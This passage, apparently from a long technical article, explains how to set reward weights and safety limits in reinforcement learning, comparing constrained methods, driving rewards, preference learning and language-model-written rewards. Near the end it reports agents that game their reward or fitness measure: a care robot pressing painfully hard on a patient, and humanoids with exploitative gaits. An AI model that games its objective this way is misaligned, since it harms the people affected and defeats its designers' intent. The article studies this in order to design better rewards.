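*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with no deaths in which the same thing happens. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The reward for each step is 1 at the base and that site's multiplier at either site. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is the most its available moves allow. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever.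 If both equal 1, every policy is equally good. The correct policy is to choose at random between the two available moves at every step, and no multipliers make it the only optimal policy.

An agent trained on this problem with the usual method kept switching policies. In one case, a multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

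Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers part of what the agent observes. During training, the agent learns a good policy for every value of the multipliers. Once deployed, it keeps updating the multipliers and adjusts its behaviour to match, without relearning. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability 1, and that the reward is close to the best possible if the step size is small. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements.

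The multiplier λ records how far the agent has fallen behind its constraint. To limit the probability of death, it would have to carry over from one mission to the next. If λ were updated after every mission under a 10% limit, it would rise by 0.9η after a death and fall by 0.1η after a survival, so nine survivals would offset one death. A passenger's risk would then depend on the outcomes of earlier missions.

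The designer could instead save the policies from different stages of training and pick one at random for each mission. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store the whole sequence of neural networks this requires, but the two-policy example would need only two.

### How the main algorithms control the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the oscillation to the update rule. Because the rule adds up past violations, λ is still high long after the agent has become safe, and still low when the agent starts taking risks again. Engineers know this as integral control, and usually combine it with two other terms:

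λ = max(0, K_P(p − δ) + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

I is the running sum of past violations, which can't fall below zero, and ∂ is the latest increase in the death rate, or zero if the rate fell. The designer chooses the constants K. The first term responds to the current violation. With K_P = 50 in the two-policy example, it adds 15 to the penalty while the agent is aggressive and subtracts 2.5 once the agent becomes cautious. The last term raises the penalty when the death rate is climbing, even if it is still below the limit.

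In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the first term removed most of the oscillation while rewards stayed high. Raising K_I alone also removed it, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. PID control can shorten the delay before λ responds, but it can't produce a steady policy when no fixed penalty meets the limit.

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and predicted to meet the limit, rather than relying on a slowly changing multiplier. If no nearby policy is predicted to meet the limit, the update only reduces the cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, found that Lagrangian methods oscillated more around the limit than methods like CPO.

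More recent tests show that PID control needs careful tuning. In a task where a simulated car pushes an object, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reported a violation rate of 51% at K_D = 1 and 99.8% at K_D = 0.001. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several limits at once, PID control followed them stably only within a narrow range of settings.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether adjusting λ during training works better than fixing it at a well-chosen value. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, picked the best one for each limit, and compared it with the plain update rule and PID control. In one task, a simple robot has to reach a series of goals, and contact with hazards adds to its cost. The table gives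 average return and cost near the end of training.

| Method | Limit of 10: return, cost | Limit of 25: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 5.8, 8.5 | 23.8, 25.5 |
| Plain update rule | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.8, 25.5 |
| PID control | 22.3, 27.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |

PID control had the highest returns here because it broke both limits. In a task where the robot had to move in a circle, PID control met both limits and had the highest return at the looser one. No method was consistently best. Spoor and colleagues set K_P to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1 for K_P, so PID control might have done better with other settings.

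In the same results, with the best fixed multiplier, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the robot's return by about three-quarters in the goal task but by only 4% in the circle task. A designer who picks a limit without knowing its effect on return in that task may give up a lot of reward for a small gain in safety.

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out another source of instability. With the policy held fixed, the exact best multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. Their method, SDLA, replaces this jump with a gradual increase. They compared it with older methods on HASARD, a set of first-person game tasks, and on simulated robots with a speed limit. All the methods in this table build on the PPO algorithm.

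| Method | Remedy Rush (HASARD, easiest level), limit of 5: reward, cost | Ant robot, limit of 25: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50.8, 52.4 | 5,978, 958 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 36.4, 5.3 | 3,206, 22.5 |
| PID control | 38.2, 4.9 | Not tested |
| SDLA | 39.1, 2.7 | 3,200, 19.7 |

Across the 18 HASARD settings, the plain method kept average cost within the limit in 3, PID control in 9 and SDLA in all 18. Most of the overshoots were small, and PID control never exceeded a limit by more than about 5%. A method that steers towards a limit tends to end up slightly above it about as often as below it.

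Averages at the end of training don't show how often a method exceeded the limit during training. The plain method exceeded it in 38.7% of training updates on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, compared with 6.7% and 13.0% for SDLA. Part of this improvement comes from a stricter standard, since SDLA would start to penalise the agent at half the limit if every episode had the same cost. But a simpler version with a fixed threshold at half the limit still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant, so the stricter standard does not explain the whole improvement.

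A designer can also let a second agent choose the weight. In *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization*, Filippini (2026) did this for a simulated computing service that had to keep the share of rejected requests below 5%. The second agent set the weight on rejections, waited while the first agent trained for 15,000 iterations, and received a reward only if the service met the limit. The weight started at 0.99 and settled between 0.8 and 0.9. This method requires no assumptions about how weights affect behaviour, but each new weight requires another round of training.

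### Average limits and limits on every episode

All these methods limit an average. For death this is often what the designer wants, because the average is the probability of dying. For harm that builds up, such as damage to a robot, an acceptable average can include some very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of costs in a task where a simulated car has to reach a goal among hazards:

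| Method | Task reward | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| PID control | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control lowered the average by about 30%, but its worst episodes were worse than those of the agent without a limit. Sauté gives each episode its own safety budget. The agent observes how much is left, and the reward becomes infinitely negative once the budget runs out. In these results, Sauté reduced the task reward by only 5%. It did worse on HASARD's Remedy Rush, where Yu and colleagues report a reward of 20.5 and a cost of 9.2, above the limit of 5.

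*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also lets the agent observe its accumulated cost. It uses this to limit the chance of going over budget or the average cost of the worst episodes, as well as the average cost over all episodes.

These budgets are better suited to limiting the damage the arena agent takes than to limiting its deaths. The agent can die at most once per episode, so a limit on every episode would require it never to die. It cannot guarantee that if every route to the exit carries some risk.

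A limit can also apply to each step. If the agent's probability of dying is at most 0.1% at each of 100 steps, its total probability of death is at most 10%. Like a survival threshold applied at every decision, a per-step limit can leave some of the allowed risk unused.

Li and colleagues prove that an agent can stay within either kind of limit throughout learning, with high probability. Their algorithm must be given a starting policy that is strictly within the limits, along with that policy's expected costs. Given neither, it breaks the limits at first, but the total violation stays bounded however long it trains. "Zero violation" here refers to expected costs, so an agent with a 10% limit on death could meet it at every stage of learning and still die in a tenth of its episodes.

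### Planning air missions with a survival floor

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, compare weights and limits on the same task. Their agents choose a complete plan for an air mission in a commercial wargame simulator, and can also decline to fly. If S is the share of target value destroyed and V is the share of crewed aircraft that survive, the score is

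R = 0.40S + 0.35V + smaller terms.

The smaller terms include those for fuel and time spent within range of the defences. Separately, a mission violates the hard limits if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if a surviving aircraft returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters closed airspace. Each mission has four or six crewed aircraft, so losing even one is a violation. The constrained agents had to keep violations to at most 5% of missions.

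The weights alone would allow heavy losses. Ignoring the smaller terms, a mission that destroys every target and loses every crewed aircraft scores 0.40, while staying at home scores 0.35. Losing one of four aircraft lowers the score by less than 0.09, so an agent that maximises this score should accept the certain loss of an aircraft if that is the only way to destroy the targets.

Bagci and colleagues trained each agent three times, on 8,000 simulated missions per run, and tested it on 3,000 new ones across five scenarios. They tested each agent's highest-ranked plan and plans drawn at random from its policy.

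| Agent | Score | Violations, best plan | Violations, random draws | Missions not carried through, best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without limits | 0.686 | 44.2% | 42.9% | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.581 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 26.7% |
| CPO | 0.497 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 54.6% |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 26.3% |
| Always stay at home | 0.340 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the unconstrained agent's violations had nothing to do with the weight on survival. Of its 1,325 violations, 1,000 were entries into closed airspace, which the score didn't include. The other 325 were losses of crewed aircraft, and 192 of these came from one training run in one scenario. That run's plan scored 0.539, while the other two runs' plans for the same scenario scored about 0.71 and lost no aircraft. Because the safe plans scored higher under the same weights, the losses in that run were a failure of training.

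A limit on the average violation rate can also hide a dangerous scenario. Bagci and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely situations and a 5% limit. A cautious plan earns 0.8 in both situations, but it violates the rules 10% of the time in the second and never in the first. Staying at home earns 0.3. If the limit applies to the average, the agent can use the cautious plan in both situations, because its average violation rate is 5%. If the limit applies to each situation separately, the agent must stay at home in the second, and its average reward drops to 0.55. In the tests, one CPO agent violated the rules in 3.4% of missions overall, but all of these were in a single scenario, where its rate was 17%.

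HardNet-PPO, the researchers' own method, was the only trained agent whose measured violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario in both kinds of test. It learns to predict the risk of each plan and gives zero probability to any plan whose predicted risk is above a threshold. During training it may still try these excluded plans, but after each violation it stops doing so for about 20 missions in that scenario. It had 317 to 332 violations per training run, compared with 2,760 to 4,332 for the unconstrained agent.

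When HardNet-PPO found a plan that worked, it scored almost as well as the unconstrained agent and broke far fewer rules. In the ten of 15 combinations of scenario and training run where this happened, it scored 0.690 and violated the rules in 16 of 2,000 test missions, while the unconstrained agent scored 0.692 with 733 violations. HardNet-PPO's overall score was lower because of two scenarios in which the constrained agents mostly stayed at home, although safe and effective plans existed. In one of these scenarios, two of its three training runs carried out the mission 58 and 64 times while exploring, but violated the rules in 55 and 54 of those attempts and never found the safe plan. The unconstrained agent did find it, but only after a period when about two-thirds of its training missions in that scenario broke the rules.

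An agent needs at least 59 missions without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan's violation rate is no higher than 5%. A strict limit during training can prevent the agent from ever getting that many. It then behaves like the hider in the arena, and its violation record looks the same as that of an agent with no safe plan. Even completing a mission doesn't guarantee achieving anything. An agent following one HardNet-PPO plan flew all 200 test missions without a violation, but it destroyed no targets and scored 0.349.

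## Choosing the weights and checking them

Setting a limit on the probability of death makes the acceptable risk explicit. A designer who uses a weighted sum makes the same decision, but it's harder to see because it's contained in the ratios between the rewards. It helps to start by deciding how high the agent's probability of dying on a mission can be before it would be better not to send it. An operator can judge that, but few people could say whether a terminal penalty of 400 is too high.

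Knox and colleagues turn the answer into a condition on the rewards. They compare a certain outcome B, such as staying put, with a gamble that ends well (C) with probability p and badly (A) otherwise. If G is the return of each outcome, the reward function is indifferent between the two options when

**G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).**

In one driving example, a crash has a return of −10, staying put −5 and a successful drive 10. Driving and staying put have equal expected returns when the probability of a successful drive is 0.25, so driving has the higher expected return whenever more than one trip in four succeeds.

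For the arena agent, let A be dying without a kill (−D), B waiting until time runs out (0) and C delivering the package (M). If q is the highest acceptable risk of death, then p = 1 − q and

**D = M(1 − q)/q.**

| Highest acceptable risk of death | Terminal penalty (D) for M = 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 400 |
| 5% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |

The penalty of 50 in many of the earlier examples corresponds to an acceptable risk of 67%, which few designers would choose if asked directly.

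The designer then sets the kill reward by deciding how much risk of death to accept for a kill that doesn't help the mission. Suppose the limit is 1% and an agent that stays alive is certain to deliver, so its continuation value is 100. With D = 400, the break-even formula gives K = 0.01 × 500/0.99, or about 5. Under these weights the courier earns 5 on average, the hider −8 and the fighter −185, so the agent delivers.

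If the designer had allowed only a 10% risk, the penalty D would be 900. The courier would then earn −95 and the hider −18, so the agent would hide. Hiding is the right choice here because the courier dies in 20% of episodes, twice the allowed risk. The remedy is to make the courier more skilful rather than to reduce the penalty.

Every other term in the reward function affects the calculation. With a time penalty of 0.1 per step, waiting for 500 steps loses the agent 50 points. If a delivery takes 200 steps and a fatal attempt ends after 100, the risk that the agent accepts at D = 400 rises from 20% to 26.5%. Restoring the 20% threshold requires raising D to 560.

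Discounting matters even more. With γ = 0.99 and no time penalty, the delivery is worth 13 points at the start, while the earlier death subtracts 146, so the accepted risk falls to 8.4%. With γ = 0.999 it is 18.4%. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting because they consider it usually part of the learning method rather than the task, but the designer needs to repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training.

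### What published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, often with help from the original researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that succeeds.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
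|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, rewarded mainly for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, rewarded for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, rewarded for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
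| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Under the first seven reward functions, crashing halfway earns a higher return than staying parked. (For the last row, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but it should be about −2,342 according to both the reward formula and the paper's result.) In the first row, each metre of progress adds 1 point and total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002. On the roundabout, the car earns 49 points per second at its best speed, so the 10-point penalty for a collision equals the reward lost in a delay of about a fifth of a second.

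The last two reward functions rank the trips correctly but still favour driving when the risk of a crash is high. At the intersection, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of trips. In the crowd, the limit is 3.8%. These trips are only about 20 and 40 metres long, respectively, so the limits equal one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for crowds, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still be acceptable. The comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while the simulators may count minor bumps, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. Real-world safety standards don't apply to the racing game.

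The estimates also rest on assumptions, such as faultless driving before the crash and, in five cases, a 1 km route. All nine reward functions rank a safe arrival highest, so a car that could always arrive safely would still do so. The weights lead to bad choices when the car can't be sure of arriving, as in bad weather or early in training.

Correcting this would require much larger penalties. The collision penalty in the roundabout reward would have to rise from 10 to about 1.27 million for staying parked to score higher than taking a 1-in-1,000 risk of crashing.

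### Timid learners

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that such a penalty would stop the car from learning, just as a large penalty can teach an unskilled arena agent to wait instead of attempting the delivery.

They reply that the penalty used in training need not always equal the penalty in the task. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty to its true value as the agent improves. The reply is convincing about the final weights, but the designer must then also choose the schedule, and habits learned while the penalty is low can last, as they did for the simulated pedestrians.

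### Other checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including comparing trips and comparing gambles. Several of the other six can reveal a wrong weight before training.

One check is to look for shaping rewards, which describe how to do the task instead of whether it succeeded. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly used them. Examples include penalties for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten publications the researchers studied closely, eight clearly used shaping rewards, and none of those eight described them separately from the true reward. A designer who keeps the two apart can report the return from each and see when an agent is earning more of one at the expense of the other.

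Two terms can also count the same outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car, so the total weight on damage is higher than either penalty's weight alone. OpenAI Five's negative reward for kills corrected a similar overlap. The designer should also look for missing terms. For example, a reward for speed and progress alone omits passenger comfort.

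If a trained agent does something unwanted, the designer can record what it did, edit a copy of the record just enough to remove the unwanted behavior, and calculate the return of both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

Rewards for partial progress need particular care. Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. A reward proportional to distance gives both the same average, but most passengers would choose the second car, since they can make other plans when a trip is cancelled.

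A paper has to describe the task completely for readers to calculate a break-even risk from it. Only one of the ten papers studied closely thoroughly specified the reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and length of a time step. Readers of the other nine would have had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

### Putting the outcomes in money

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which removes the need for separate weights. Some of these prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020.

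Pathare and colleagues' truck receives a reward of €4.41 for arriving, which is the lowest calculated cost of the trip, €3.68, plus a 20% profit margin. With equal weights, a truck that drives at this cost earns €0.73 per trip and loses about €1,002 if it crashes halfway. Sending it is therefore worthwhile if it crashes on fewer than 0.073% of trips, or less than about once every 4,100 km. This limit is about 4,000 times stricter than the one implied by the reward for driving through crowds.

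The collision penalty still depends on whose losses the designer counts. The truck's €1,000 penalty covers only the part of an insurance claim that the vehicle's owner pays. If one collision in 1,000 killed someone, the official American value of a statistical life would add $11,600 to the average cost of a collision, over ten times that penalty.

### Trial and error

Most designers write a weighted sum, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the weights. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

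Booth and colleagues tested reward functions in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has to go without hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked them by how well the agents did at the real task over all of training.

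The rankings of reward functions barely carried over from one setup to another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. Between two learning rates it was 0.11, and between pairs of learning algorithms, tested on 107 reward functions, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Weights tuned for one algorithm may therefore work badly with another. The scores behind the rankings cover all of training, so they partly measure how fast agents learned rather than how well they finally behaved.

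The researchers then gave 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same world. Of their final rewards, 83% led to the right optimal policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded an earlier version that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

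A common mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how often the agent could collect the reward. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for thirst alone and 0.3 for hunger alone. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent then receives 0.3 at every step, an unintended survival bonus for staying hungry.

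Watching agents is still useful. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and for correcting the main reward when an agent's behaviour shows the designer that the task should be defined differently.

### Sweeps over penalties and discount factors

Instead of guessing the weights, a designer can run a sweep, which is a systematic series of training runs with different values. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking such runs, reports sweeps on SafeLife in *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*. SafeLife is a set of grid worlds in which living patterns grow and change. The agents received a penalty, with weight λ, for disturbing patterns unrelated to their task. The sweeps measured side effects, not deaths, but the trade-off with the task is similar.

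When agents had to remove patterns, small values of λ made little difference to safety or performance. Performance dropped quickly once λ reached about 0.35, and side effects fell to near zero only after that drop. No value in between gave a good compromise. When agents had to create patterns, they achieved either moderately high rewards or few side effects, and every agent in the sweep scored worse overall than one that did nothing.

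In a third task, finding an exit, the sweep varied both λ and the discount factor, but the discount factor had little effect. Larger penalties reduced side effects, but no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. The agents were therefore limited by what they could learn, and no penalty in the range would solve that.

The discount factor mattered for learning to create patterns, because exploring agents often destroyed a new pattern by accident soon after making it. At γ = 0.97, losing a pattern 20 steps later cancels only 54% of the reward for making it, so the agent still gains from the attempt. With a discount factor close to 1, the agent would gain almost nothing and might never learn to make patterns.

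The main weakness of sweeps is the amount of compute they need. The arena agent has four reward weights, but only their ratios matter, so a sweep has to cover three ratios and the discount factor. Ten values of each would make 10,000 combinations, each of which needs several training runs. A policy that takes the weights as an input, like the truck's, reduces the compute needed to try many combinations.

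### Learning weights from people's comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two episodes they prefer than to put numbers on outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to check a reward function. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely the function's ranking of episodes matches a person's. Without ties, it is the number of pairs both rank the same way minus the number they rank oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

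The options can include gambles. In their driving example, arriving returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing therefore has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. If the designer finds a 10% risk unacceptable but agrees with the other five comparisons, the five agreements and one disagreement give a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

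Cutting the crash penalty from 50 to 1 would not change that score, and correcting the error would require a penalty above 90. Weights can thus score fairly high and still get the only comparison that involves risk wrong, so the designer should include several gambles and examine each disagreement.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score helps people choose weights. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. All of them could see the returns of both clips, and six also saw the score. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of tests for the group with the score and 20% for the other group. The groups were small and the results varied widely within each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Tuning was still slow,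 taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without.

An algorithm can instead learn the reward from the comparisons. The standard method assumes that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

1/(1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)),

and adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the person's choices. A difference of 1 in return corresponds to a 73% preference, and a difference of 3 to 95%.

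This method can give badly wrong results about risk when the comparisons are obvious. Suppose that people prefer delivering to waiting 99% of the time, and waiting to dying 99% of the time. If the learned reward depends only on these three outcomes, both differences in return are about 4.6, so M and D are equal and the agent will accept up to a 50% risk of death. Nobody expressed that preference; the method produces it by treating agreement between people as a measure of how much an outcome matters.

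Muslimani, Du and colleagues propose Soft-TAC, a training objective that limits the influence of any single comparison, so mislabelled pairs do less damage. It matched or beat the standard method in three simulated control tasks. In its ideal form, however, Soft-TAC depends only on which option people prefer, so any positive M and D would fit the two comparisons above equally well. With either method, the designer has to ask people about gambles to learn how much risk they accept.

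### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the weights a designer has written as evidence of what the designer wants. As Booth and colleagues describe it, the method infers the true reward from those weights, which are most informative about the environments where the designer tested them. Participants in their study had difficulties with the opposite-corner layout, which supports this view of how people design rewards.

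Suppose a designer sets the penalty D = 50, with M = 100 and K = 10, and is satisfied when the arena agent behaves like the courier. Any penalty below 500 would have produced the same choice among the three policies, so the designer's satisfaction is evidence only that D should be below 500. Now suppose a new arena is more dangerous, and the courier delivers in 60% of episodes and dies in the other 40%. The courier is then better than the hider only if D is below 184. An agent that took D = 50 literally would attempt the delivery, while one that considered every value below 500 would have reason to be careful or ask the designer.

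*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that searches for test environments that would help settle such questions. In experiments with a simulated designer whose true weights were known, the method found better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how hard they looked. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current weights made the self-driving car crash. A designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped it. Real designers may be less consistent than the simulated one, and the method can only reweight outcomes that the reward function already measures.

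### Evolved and machine-written rewards

In automatic search, the agent learns from a reward, and the designer judges the result by a separate score called fitness. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), early work tried every candidate reward in a limited range. Later methods evolved small reward programs or tuned the weights of predefined terms on a large scale. An evolutionary method trains agents under a population of rewards, keeps the rewards that lead to high fitness, and varies them to produce the next generation.

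The fitness should then reflect how much risk the designer accepts. If it counts only deliveries, the search favors a penalty for dying only when that penalty helps the agent deliver. If the designer accepts up to a 20% risk of death, the fitness could be the share of missions that succeed minus four times the share that end in death. The search can then use any penalty that helps agents learn.

More recent systems use a language model to write the rewards. Eureka, an early example, gives the model a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code. The model writes several reward functions as short programs, and the system trains an agent with each one. The system keeps the best and returns statistics on how each term changed during training, and the model then revises the reward. In one round on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the best of eight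 rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six methods of this kind on four sets of simulated robot tasks, with the same amount of training for each. REvolve, which evolves several populations of rewards, did best on three of the four sets, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. Gains shrank over later rounds, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model was mainly adjusting their weights. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested separately, only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final one.

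A high fitness did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. On humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two human raters judged the behaviour of all nine unnatural. The researchers then handwrote two simple programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. The problem was therefore the fitness measure, and a better search would only have exploited it more thoroughly.

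Letting another model judge videos of the agent doesn't reliably solve this. The human raters' judgements of success agreed well with the benchmark scores for robot arms (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Contact force, for example, is hard to see in a video. The study used only two raters, both among the paper's authors.

### Weights that change during training

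Some methods adjust the weights while the agent learns. Constrained training does this with a multiplier, and Filippini's method uses an agent that sets the weights. Filippini's method has so far been tested only on one simple server-scaling problem, without a comparison to other ways of choosing weights.

When a language model trains on several rewards, it may master one long before another, and small random variations in the mastered reward then interfere with learning the other. To reduce this interference, *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. On a tool-use benchmark, this raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on the model and training algorithm.

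The method would be risky for an agent that can die. Suppose the arena agent receives 1 for delivering and 1 for surviving, and it delivers in 80% of episodes and dies in 20%. Both rewards have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, so they get equal weights. If training cuts deaths to 1% while deliveries stay at 80%, survival's coefficient falls to 0.1 and its share of the total weight drops from a half to a sixth. The method would weaken the incentive that keeps the agent alive because the agent had become better at surviving. The designer can multiply the automatic weights by fixed priorities, but survival's share would still fall as deaths became rarer.

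### An order of work

Whatever method they use to choose the weights, designers should write down the acceptable risk for the whole mission, and the acceptable extra risk for each intermediate gain, before training any agents. Designers who decide only after watching agents may accept whatever risk the current agent takes.

The next step is to compute the break-even risks from the complete reward function, including the per-step rewards, along with the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode. For the arena agent, a 20% limit without discounting led to M = 100, K = 5 and D = 400.

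A few trajectories written by hand can then reveal errors that the break-even risks miss:

| Episode or gamble | Return |
|---|---|
| Delivers without fighting | 100 |
| Waits until time runs out | 0 |
| 80% chance of delivering, 20% chance of dying | 0 |
| Makes 3 kills, then dies | −385 |
| Makes 21 kills and never delivers | 105 |

The first four returns match the designer's intentions. The last is higher than the return for delivering, so if new opponents keep arriving, the agent maximizes its return by staying to fight. Subtracting the agent's kill rewards at the end of the episode would remove this incentive without changing the penalty for death.

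A sweep can now concentrate on values near the calculated ones. Testing penalties of 200, 400 and 800 with two discount factors, and five training runs per combination, would take 30 runs. If the agent stops delivering somewhere in this range, the designer can add values around that point. Differences between runs with the same weights point to a problem in training.

The last step is to test the trained agents on new missions and record deaths, deliveries and time-outs separately. The total return can't replace these figures, because agents with very different death rates can have the same return. With M = 100 and D = 400, an agent that delivers in 84% of missions and dies in 16% has an average return of 20, the same as an agent that delivers in 20% and never dies. If the acceptable risk of death is 1% per mission, it takes about 300 missions without a death to show with 95% confidence that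 the agent meets it. If an agent dies too often, comparing its return with that of a safer policy shows whether the training or the weights are the cause.
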